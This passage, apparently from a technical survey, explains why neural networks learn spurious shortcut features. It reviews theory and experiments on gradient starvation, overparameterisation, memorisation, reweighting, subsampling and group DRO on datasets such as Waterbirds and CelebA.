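With 1,000 dimensions, this means about 124 examples for the shortcut and 20,000 for the core feature. A different learning rate would change both numbers but not their ratio, which is (v + Δ)/Δ, or 161. Under squared loss, gradient descent converges fastest in the directions where the inputs vary most, and here they vary most along the line between the two clouds.

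Jain and colleagues describe the model as first aligning with the shortcut and later turning away from it, referring to the angle of the weights. As in the four-point model, the component along the shortcut rises to a fixed level and stays there while the core component grows. The speed differs because squared loss has a finite target output, which the weights approach at a constant rate, whereas exponential loss and cross-entropy keep falling as the output grows, but by less and less. Since most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the logarithmic decay probably better describes the late stages of their training.

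### Three phases of bias

The same equations describe two sub-populations that differ in size, in variance and slightly in their labelling rule. Jain and colleagues define bias as a difference in loss between the two, and show that it can change direction twice during training:

1. At first the model does better on the sub-population where the shortcut works best. This tends to be the larger one with the smaller variance, because its labels are more uniform.
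2. It then does better on the sub-population with the larger variance, whose examples have a stronger effect on the weights.
3. In the end it favours the sub-population with the larger product of its share of the data and its standard deviation (the square root of its variance). This rule is accurate for small learning rates.

In one example, sub-population A makes up 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while B makes up 25% and has a variance of 0.5. The product of data share and standard deviation is 0.75 × √0.1 ≈ 0.24 for A and 0.25 × √0.5 ≈ 0.18 for B. The model favours A, then B, then A again. A researcher who measured the bias only near the beginning and at the end would miss the period when the model favours B.

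Jain and colleagues looked for these reversals in settings that break the theory's assumptions. Two reversals appeared in networks with two to five layers and 2 to 1,024 units in the hidden layer, trained on artificial data with cross-entropy. They also appeared with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. A weight penalty changed which sub-population the network favoured at the end of training.

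On MNIST, a two-layer network had to detect whether a digit was rotated, with the digits 0 to 4 as one sub-population and 5 to 9 as the other. The bias reversed once when both sub-populations had balanced labels and twice when the labels were unbalanced. On CIFAR-10, changing the sizes of the sub-populations made almost no difference until late in training, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from CelebA is weaker. The researchers trained only a new last layer on top of an existing network and tried various pairs of facial attributes. Some pairs showed a reversal, but several did not.

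### What the linear models leave out

Neither model can memorise individual examples. In the four-point dataset, all counter-examples with the same label are identical, so they have no distinguishing details to memorise. In the model of Jain and colleagues, training uses each example only once, so there is no gap between training and test performance. The only way either model can fit counter-examples better is to rely more on the core feature.

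Longer training can therefore only help these models, though perhaps very slowly. A large network trained on the same fifty counter-examples in every epoch can also memorise them. The Waterbirds network trained for 300 epochs seems to have done this at least partly, so slow decay alone doesn't explain its low worst-group accuracy.

The core feature is also linear in both models. A cow's shape is a much more complicated function of an image's pixels than the background colour is, and this difference can make a network learn the core feature even later or not at all.

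### Gradient starvation

Once a network uses one feature to classify an example confidently, that example contributes little to the gradient, so its other features get little further training. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

They analysed a small non-linear network on a task where every example of one class contains a common feature and a fraction r also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfect evidence. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under assumptions about the starting weights, an input with only the rare feature then gets a probability of at most

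1 / (1 + e^(−r · ln((1 − δ)/δ)))

If a tenth of the examples contain the rare feature and training stops at 99.99% confidence, confidence in the rare feature is limited to 72%. At one example in a hundred, the limit is 52%. The probability stays above one half, so the label is still correct, and the paper goes too far in concluding that the network is unable to classify such inputs. But the limit rises very slowly as δ falls. At r = 0.1, δ has to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the limit reaches 99%.

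The failure was clearer in an experiment with photographs, in which Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a training set. The network classified 100% of similarly altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training set had no counter-examples, so the network was never penalised for relying on brightness.

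*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns the idea into a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

so that strengthening one feature in the data weakens the response to the other. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy with a weight penalty when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features are weakly coupled, meaning that they occur partly in the same examples. The proof covers two classes and two features, and it treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks.

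Under this theorem, the weaker feature remains suppressed even at the optimum, the end point of training. The four-point model, by contrast, stops relying on the shortcut if training continues long enough. In a small two-dimensional example from the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both input features. After a slight shift in the data made a straight boundary possible, the network used only one feature. Longer training, dropout and a weight penalty did not get it to use the other.

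The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's outputs. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident, so examples it already classifies correctly keep contributing to the gradient. On CelebA, a version of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. This version has four settings to tune that standard training lacks, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

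On Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit predicts its class in training but usually points to the wrong class at test, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The researchers chose the settings using the test data and present the result as a probe of which features a network learns. The network still learned the colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, the same as the standard network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, and the digit's shape could outweigh them. Besides starvation, the baseline is low because a quarter of the labels in this dataset are wrong, so colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

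### A proof for a non-linear core feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task that no linear model can solve. An input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label in a fraction p of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

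LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a network with one hidden layer on logistic loss, drawing fresh examples for every step. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns XOR in about ln(d)/η steps when there is no shortcut. They proved that when the shortcut is present, accuracy after about the same number of steps approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on counter-examples as d grows.

The proof follows the weights through two stages. In the first, the shortcut and XOR weights are small and both grow exponentially, but the shortcut's initial push is about √d times larger because a single input number carries it. In the second, the shortcut dominates the output, so the network classifies majority examples with a growing margin and their gradients shrink. This slows the shortcut's growth and almost stops XOR's. The effect is gradient starvation, and the analysis doesn't treat the network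 as linear.

The theorem assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough hidden layer and large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of counter-examples, 1 − p, shrinks faster than 1/ln d as the number of dimensions, d, grows, so it describes datasets in which counter-examples are very rare when d is large. It also gives no guarantee about what happens if training continues.

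In simulations with 100 dimensions and a fixed share of counter-examples, the shortcut dominated when that share was 10%. When the share was large enough, the shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, and several hidden units began to learn XOR after around 500 steps. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, although some units still responded to the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with a simplified model of a single hidden unit. The shortcut first reaches an equilibrium that depends on the same quantity as in the four-point dataset, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the XOR weight starts at a small value w₀, it then overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of about

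ln(√(ln(p/(1 − p))) / w₀) / [2p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p))]

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For w₀ = 0.01, this is about 13 when 10% of examples are counter-examples, 59 when 1% are and 404 when 0.1% are. The calculation ignores the effect of the growing XOR weight on the shortcut, and a proof for a whole network with a fixed share of counter-examples is still missing.

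## Why a large network keeps the shortcut and memorises the rest

Unlike the linear models of the previous section, a large network can memorise the counter-examples and keep the shortcut for everything else. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies when this happens, first by varying model size and then with a proof.

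### Worst-group error as models grow

They trained on CelebA and Waterbirds with *reweighting*, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set so that all groups count equally. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet10, a small image network, from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed pretrained network, multiplied the output by a random matrix and set negative values to zero. They then trained only a logistic regression on the resulting random features, and varied the model's size by changing the number of features from 1 to 10,000.

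| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit every training example | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, but the large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had fitted all of those training examples. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so increasing model size hurt worst-group performance by removing the benefit of reweighting.

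A large model could in principle learn the same patterns as the small one and memorise the few examples those patterns miss. It would then have no training error and a low error in every group. Training evidently leads instead to a solution that relies on the shortcut, so a lack of capacity can't explain this result.

### Simulations with adjustable noise

To find out which datasets cause the problem, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial examples with 200 inputs each. Each of the 100 core inputs equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 100. Each of the other 100 inputs equals the shortcut's value plus noise with a variance of 1. The shortcut matches the label in 90% of the examples.

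Averaging the core inputs leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the signal, so even the best rule based on them mislabels about 16% of examples. Averaging the shortcut inputs leaves noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the shortcut's value can be identified with almost no errors.

With the same kind of random-feature model as on Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group test error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit the training set. The error levelled off at about 55% in very large models. When the researchers replaced the shortcut's signal with pure noise, a large model did best instead.

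They then changed one property of the data at a time:

- **Majority share.** At 50%, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. The higher the share of majority examples, the more a large model lost.
- **Noise.** Small models did better than large ones only when the noise variance of the core inputs was at least as high as that of the shortcut inputs. Making the shortcut clearer increased the harm in large models but made little difference to small ones.

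Size raised worst-group error only when the majority share and the clarity of the shortcut were both high enough.

### Counting the examples to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the counter-examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise every example that this feature misclassifies, in both the majority and the minority.

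Suppose that the core feature misjudges 16% of 3,000 examples and that the shortcut has no noise:

| Majority share | To memorise when using the shortcut | To memorise when using the core feature | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 480 | Shortcut |
| 90% | 300 | 480 | Shortcut |
| 80% | 600 | 480 | Core feature |
| 50% | 1,500 | 480 | Core feature |

Relying on the shortcut requires less memorisation than the alternative when the majority group makes up more than 84% of the examples. This simple count ignores margins. It treats an example that the feature only just gets right as needing no memorisation, and one that it gets badly wrong as no harder to memorise than a near miss.

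### The proof, step by step

The proof uses a linear classifier with one core input, one shortcut input and N noise inputs unrelated to the label. The *margin* of an example is its label times the classifier's output, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

1. **Noise inputs allow memorisation.** When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding α times one example's noise vector to the weights changes the output on that example by αs, where s is the squared length of the vector. It hardly changes the output on any other example, in training or at test.
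2. **Each memorised example adds to the weight norm.** Raising an example's margin by m takes α = m/s, which adds α²s = m²/s to the squared norm of the weights. Because the vectors are almost perpendicular, these costs simply add up.
3. **Training without end favours the smallest norm.** If some classifier fits every example, gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.
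4. **The shortcut needs a smaller norm when counter-examples are rare.** Some classifier that ignores the core feature has a squared norm of at most a constant plus another constant times n_min/s, where n_min is the number of counter-examples. Every classifier that ignores the shortcut has a squared norm of at least a constant times n/s, where n is the number of all examples.

The full proof also covers classifiers that use both features. It shows that with enough noise inputs, the max-margin solution very probably has a worst-group test error of at least two thirds. With no noise inputs, a reweighted model trained on similar data has a worst-group test error below one quarter.

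The theorem assumes that the shortcut is nearly noiseless, that the core feature has at least as much noise as signal, and that the noise vectors are short enough that memorising requires large weights. It also requires at least 100 counter-examples and a majority share of at least 2,000/2,001, or about 99.95%, which means more than 200,000 training examples. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists under these conditions, but the evidence for datasets with a 90% majority comes from the simulations.

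Step 2 also shows how to include margins in the count. An example costs the square of the amount by which its margin would otherwise fall short of 1. If N is very large and the weights on the two features add little to the norm, the 3,000 examples have these average costs, in units of 1/s:

| Majority share | Shortcut only | Core feature only | Error on new counter-examples when the classifier uses both |
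|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.46 | 39% |

If a classifier can use only one of the two features, the choice with the smaller weight norm still switches between the core feature and the shortcut, now at a majority of about 87%. The classifier with the smallest norm overall uses both features, and its reliance on the shortcut changes gradually with the size of the majority. It gives the shortcut about 1.2 times the weight of the core feature at a 90% majority and about 0.7 times at 80%. The predicted error of 58% is close to the 55% at which the simulated models levelled off, even though those models memorised through random features instead of separate noise inputs.

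### Why reweighting fades and removing data doesn't

Reweighting has no effect on the max-margin solution. For large margins, the logistic loss on an example is close to e^(−margin), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln w))

A weight of 9 therefore acts like subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from the margin. This matters while margins are small, but when a model can fit every example, its margins grow without limit as training continues, and a fixed difference of 2.2 becomes negligible. A small model that can't fit every example keeps making errors, so the weights continue to influence it.

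Reweighting can still help a large model that trains for a limited time, by removing the statistical skew described in the previous section. But memorising the counter-examples still requires the same network weights. In the example with 3,000 points and a 90% majority, this is true even though each of the 300 counter-examples counts nine times as much.

*Subsampling* removes examples at random from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In the same example, this leaves 300 majority examples and 300 counter-examples. A network that uses the shortcut still has to memorise 300 examples, but one that uses the core feature now has to memorise only about 96.

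On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample of only 3.4% of the training images had a worst-group test error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, which was too small to fit the training set, had 25.6%. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, on Waterbirds and in the simulation. Sagawa and colleagues see a tension because low worst-group error seemed to require giving up either the large model or most of the data.

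Many practical cases lie between a model that can fit everything and one with almost unlimited data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied one of them, in which researchers retrain only the last layer of a network. The layer often has fewer weights than there are examples, and it can't fit them all. For two classes with normally distributed features and squared loss, they derived the weight on the rare class that makes the error rates of the two classes equal:

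ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ / (2π − δ)

Here π is the rare class's share of the data and δ is the number of model weights divided by the number of examples. The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual class weight is 4 and the correct one is 7. As δ approaches 2π, the required class weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no class weight makes the errors equal. Where the formula applies, weighting did better than removing data. The analysis covers rare classes, although the general method also allows weights for groups.

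### When the core feature has no noise

In Sagawa and colleagues' theory, the network relies on the shortcut because the core feature is noisier. Nagarajan and colleagues object that in many tasks the core feature isn't noisy at all, so a classifier that used it correctly would have nothing to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but suggest that the network might still rely on the shortcut if an accurate rule based on the core feature needs larger weights.

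Nagarajan and colleagues found such a difference in weights. They trained max-margin classifiers on random features of MNIST digits, with no shortcut in the data, and the norm of the weights increased with the number of training images. The same happened on CIFAR-10. They suspect that larger datasets contain more unusual images, but they report the increase without explaining it.

Let w_all be the smallest weights that separate all the examples by the core features alone, and w_min the smallest that separate only the counter-examples. Because counter-examples are few, w_min has a much smaller norm. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and something like w_min for the counter-examples. The gap between the two norms is the *geometric skew*. The argument resembles the memorisation count, except that the extra norm comes from fitting many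 varied examples with one rule and not from noise.

With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1, they proved that the max-margin solution's weight on the shortcut, w_s, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

The theorem makes the same assumptions about the core features as the result on slow decay. In the four-point dataset, separating the counter-examples takes the same weights as separating everything, so r = 1, the upper limit is zero, and the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut.

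The lower limit on w_s is informative only when the skew is large. Reversing the shortcut lowers an example's margin by 2w_s, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified if w_s is above one half. The theorem guarantees that w_s is this large only when r is below 1/16. For larger r, it doesn't establish whether the classifier fails.

In an experiment with MNIST digits and an added two-valued shortcut, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on a reversed test set fell steadily as the shortcut's correlation with the label in training rose. Neural networks also lost accuracy. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs were tinted bluish and a few greenish, with no correlation between tint and label. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by about 20 points or more. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference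 between two colour channels.

### Shortcuts without overparameterisation

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a positive weight on the shortcut doesn't necessarily cause errors. They look for conditions under which a model with a perfect core feature does worse than guessing on new counter-examples.

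Their linear model has 300 inputs. The first is a shortcut with the values +10 and −10, the second is the label itself, and the remaining 298 are noise. They trained it on 1,000 examples with a 90% majority and tested it on data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The model fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 epochs. It correctly classified about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new counter-examples.

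A weight of 1 on the second input would have classified every example correctly. But the shortcut input is ten times as large, so it produces the same output with a tenth of the weight and a hundredth of the squared norm. The network can then fit the counter-examples through the noise inputs. Adding the counter-examples' noise vectors to the weights raises their margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d, while the disturbance to other examples grows only as √d.

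Puli and colleagues proved that, in a large enough training set, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if three conditions hold. For n training examples, of which k are counter-examples, and d inputs, the conditions are that k is less than n/10, d is at least a constant times k · ln(3n), and the shortcut's size exceeds a constant times √(d/k). Accuracy on new counter-examples is then at most 50%.

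The model in the experiment has fewer weights than training examples, so it isn't overparameterised in the usual sense. It only needs enough noise inputs to memorise the roughly one hundred counter-examples, so the number of parameters per counter-example may matter more than the number per training example. However, the theorem doesn't specify its constants, and it requires the shortcut to be much larger than the core feature.

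Puli and colleagues propose giving all examples the same margin. In their linear task, which has fewer inputs than examples, only a classifier that uses the core feature alone can do this. A classifier that relies on the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than counter-examples. They tested four loss functions that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling, the penalty on outputs proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation.

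On Waterbirds, the four methods raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, and on CelebA from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Without group labels for tuning, the gain on CelebA was larger, from 57.5% to between 70.3% and 76.7%. These are averages of only two runs, and the 72.8% CelebA baseline has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The Waterbirds baseline is well below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached with more tuning.

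### What theory predicts about size

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) separates the effect of model size from that of reweighting. It measures how strongly a model's output still follows the label when the core feature is swapped for an unrelated one and only the shortcut remains. In ordinary linear regression with more examples than inputs and no weight penalty, this measure is zero on average. But a random-feature model with far more parameters than examples behaves like linear regression with a weight penalty, even if the researcher applies none, so the shortcut keeps some influence.

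Without an explicit penalty, the strength of the built-in penalty is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. It also increases with the non-linearity of the activation function, which is applied to each random feature. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so in this theory, making an already very large model larger has almost no further effect. This fits the levelling off in the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues.

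In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that in a simple setting, no learning rule that fits all the training data can satisfy certain conditions meant to ensure fairness or robustness. A rule that doesn't fit every training example can satisfy them in the same setting.

Size also has benefits that these results leave out. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier needs many more parameters than examples to fit noisy data and still keep a large average distance between inputs and its decision boundary. The theorem covers test data from the same distribution as the training data, so it helps explain why average accuracy improves with size but doesn't apply when a shortcut reverses.

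### Larger pretrained networks in practice

The finding that larger networks do worse on the worst group came from training with reweighting, either from scratch or on random features. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested standard training instead, on image and language networks of varying width and depth. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

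These results don't contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found high worst-group error at every size under standard training. If a small model already relies on the shortcut, making it larger can't raise that error much. The improvement in pretrained models is new. It may occur because larger pretrained networks represent birds more clearly. The core feature would then misclassify fewer examples, leaving fewer to memorise.

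LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, showed how much the answer depends on balancing. They balanced the classes, which requires no group labels, and fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters until the loss was very low. Besides the three usual datasets, they used CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

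With a suitable balancing method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points where they fitted the whole training set and by up to 40 points where they didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most clearly on CivilComments.

The results depended on the method, much as the theory predicts. Giving more weight to the rarer class, or sampling it more often, at first improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, but that accuracy collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the small group within the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA. Removing examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA.

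On Waterbirds, however, removing examples lowered worst-group accuracy. Landbirds are the larger class, and cutting their number to about a third also removed most of the landbirds on water, which are counter-examples. Unlike subsampling by group, subsampling by class therefore doesn't always reduce the majority's share within each class. Combining the two approaches, by removing some of the larger class and sampling the rest evenly, worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

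Other studies find that size has little effect in either direction. In *AGRO* (2022), larger and better pretrained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two stayed the same. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares four image networks, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, on seven datasets. The larger networks tended to do slightly better overall, but did not consistently do better on the worst-off group.

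Much larger models also learn shortcuts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three picked up habits from accidental correlations in these examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model showed these habits most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 124 kinds of misleading correlation on 15 large models that answer questions about images. Even the best models often relied on these correlations.

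It is also uncertain how well the max-margin solution describes networks trained for a normal length of time. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layer of several networks on held-out data and compared its weights with the max-margin solution. After ten times the usual number of steps, the weights still hadn't converged to it. The smallest margin in a group was a poor predictor of test accuracy on that group, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

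The group balance of the held-out data explained the results much better. Retraining improved worst-group accuracy only when these data were more balanced than the original training set. This agrees with the role of the majority share in Sagawa and colleagues' theory, but it doesn't confirm that the smallest norm is the reason.

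## What early stopping and weight penalties do

The theory in the previous section applies to networks that fit every training example. Early stopping and a strong weight penalty both keep a network from doing so, which might prevent memorisation. When Sagawa and colleagues tested both methods in 2019, the effect on accuracy depended on the training objective. On Waterbirds and CelebA, both methods lowered worst-group accuracy under standard training but raised it when combined with group DRO, in one case by 47 points.

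### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

L_worst(θ) = max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the n_g training examples in group g

The aim is a low loss on any mixture of the groups that might appear at test time. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the worst group's loss, and minimising the worst group's loss is enough. Every training example needs a group label, but the network doesn't use these labels at test time.

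Training only on the worst group at each step tends to be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group g a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1. After computing the loss on examples from group g, the algorithm multiplies q_g by e^(η · loss), rescales the weights and takes a gradient step in proportion to q_g. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain weight quickly. With η = 0.1, two groups with equal starting weights and constant losses of 2.0 and 0.1 reach a weight ratio of about 45 to 1 after 20 updates each.

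Once a network fits every training example, group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a proof covering any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weighting changes at every step. In a linear model, each example's gradient points along its input, so training can only add multiples of the training inputs to the starting weights. If the model has more weights than there are examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of weights reachable in this way fits all the labels exactly under squared loss, and standard training, reweighting and group DRO all converge to it.

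Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They also showed that a weight penalty doesn't change the end point much unless it is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data. These results describe training that continues indefinitely, so they don't contradict the lead that group DRO still had on Waterbirds after 300 epochs.

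### Results with a limited fit

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA. They trained BERT, a language network, on MultiNLI. Both networks started from pretrained weights. Full training took 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. Early stopping ended training after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The strong weight penalty was λ = 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001.

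| Dataset and training | Standard training: worst group in training | Standard training: worst group at test | Group DRO: worst group in training | Group DRO: worst group at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full training | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, full training | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
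| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, full training | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's gains came with some loss of average accuracy. With early stopping, its average test accuracy was 93.2% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 81.4% on MultiNLI, 0.6 to 4.2 points lower than with full training.

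The table has no row for a strong penalty on MultiNLI because the penalty didn't work there. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than that of BERT without a penalty. They don't explain the failure. Early stopping did help on the same task, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

The rows also differ in learning rate, not only in the penalty or the number of epochs. Training with a strong penalty required a smaller learning rate to be stable, 100 times smaller on Waterbirds and 10 times smaller on CelebA. Comparing the two objectives within a row is safer because they share these settings.

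Even within a row, an epoch may differ between the two objectives. The version of group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues analyse draws examples from all groups equally often. If an epoch on Waterbirds consists of 4,795 such draws, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times, compared with once in standard training. Balanced sampling may therefore account for part of the 86.0% after one epoch.

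A further experiment shows how much balance alone achieves. Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training, equal sampling of all groups and group DRO, and tuned the penalty and the stopping epoch for each:

| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

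On the two image datasets, equal sampling accounted for almost nine tenths of the improvement. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than standard training, apparently because it emphasised the rarest group too much and the others too little. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a group's weight when other groups have a higher loss.

### Which examples stay unfitted

If a network can't fit every training example, the objective determines which ones it doesn't fit. Suppose a network trained on the 500 cows and 500 camels can't memorise anything, but recognises an animal's shape well enough to classify 90% of the images in every group correctly.

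| Rule | Average loss | Loss of the worst group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, with 95% confidence | 0.20 | 3.00 | 95% | 0% |
| Shape, with 90% confidence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 90% | 90% |

Standard training favours the background, while group DRO favours the shape. Under standard training, a network that used both clues would still misclassify the counter-examples, because the background is the more reliable clue in the training set and the combination with the lowest average loss follows it whenever the two disagree.

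The Waterbirds results follow this pattern. With the strong penalty, standard training misclassified about 115 of the 4,795 training images. Its accuracy was lowest on waterbirds on land, at 35.7%, or 20 of 56 images. That group therefore accounted for about 36 of the errors, almost a third, although it makes up only 1.2% of the data.

Sagawa and colleagues describe this as sacrificing the worst group for the average. That fits CelebA, where, with a strong penalty, group DRO had lower average training accuracy than standard training (95.0% against 95.7%). It doesn't fit Waterbirds, where group DRO also had the higher average (99.1% against 97.6%). There, the penalised network from standard training could evidently have fitted more counter-examples without losing average accuracy. Perhaps using the shortcut required smaller weights, or the learning rate was too low for standard training to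 finish.

Even a penalised network generalises less well on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.06 for a group of 1,000, so the network has to reach a lower training loss on the smaller group. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. At C = 4, the correction was too large on Waterbirds, and the network began to do worse on landbirds on land.

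Group DRO also works to some extent with imprecise groups. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

In later experiments too, regularisation worked best when combined with some correction for the shortcut. In a 2020 study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered worst-group error but raised average error in large models trained with reweighting. It made little difference in models too small to fit the training set. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studies methods that train a network to ignore parts of an image that people have marked as irrelevant. For most of these methods, worst-group accuracy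 depended strongly on the weight penalty and hardly at all on the share of images that were marked.

Group DRO isn't a reliable improvement for current language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to classify passages in messages between patients and clinicians. Ordinary group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by almost two points on average. A variant that raises the weight only of groups with a persistently high loss improved all four models, and stronger regularisation reduced its validation loss in all nine groups. These groups are types of communication that differ in frequency and difficulty, so the experiment doesn't test how group DRO affects shortcuts.

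### How much of the late fit is memorisation

If standard training had fitted the remaining counter-examples after the first epoch only by memorising them, worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds would have stayed near 6.7% instead of rising to 60.0%. Comparing the gains in training and at test gives a rough estimate of how much of the late fit carried over to new examples:

| Dataset | Gain on the worst group in training | Gain on the worst group at test | Share that carried over |
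|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9 points | 53.3 points | 57% |
| CelebA | 85.7 points | 16.1 points | 19% |
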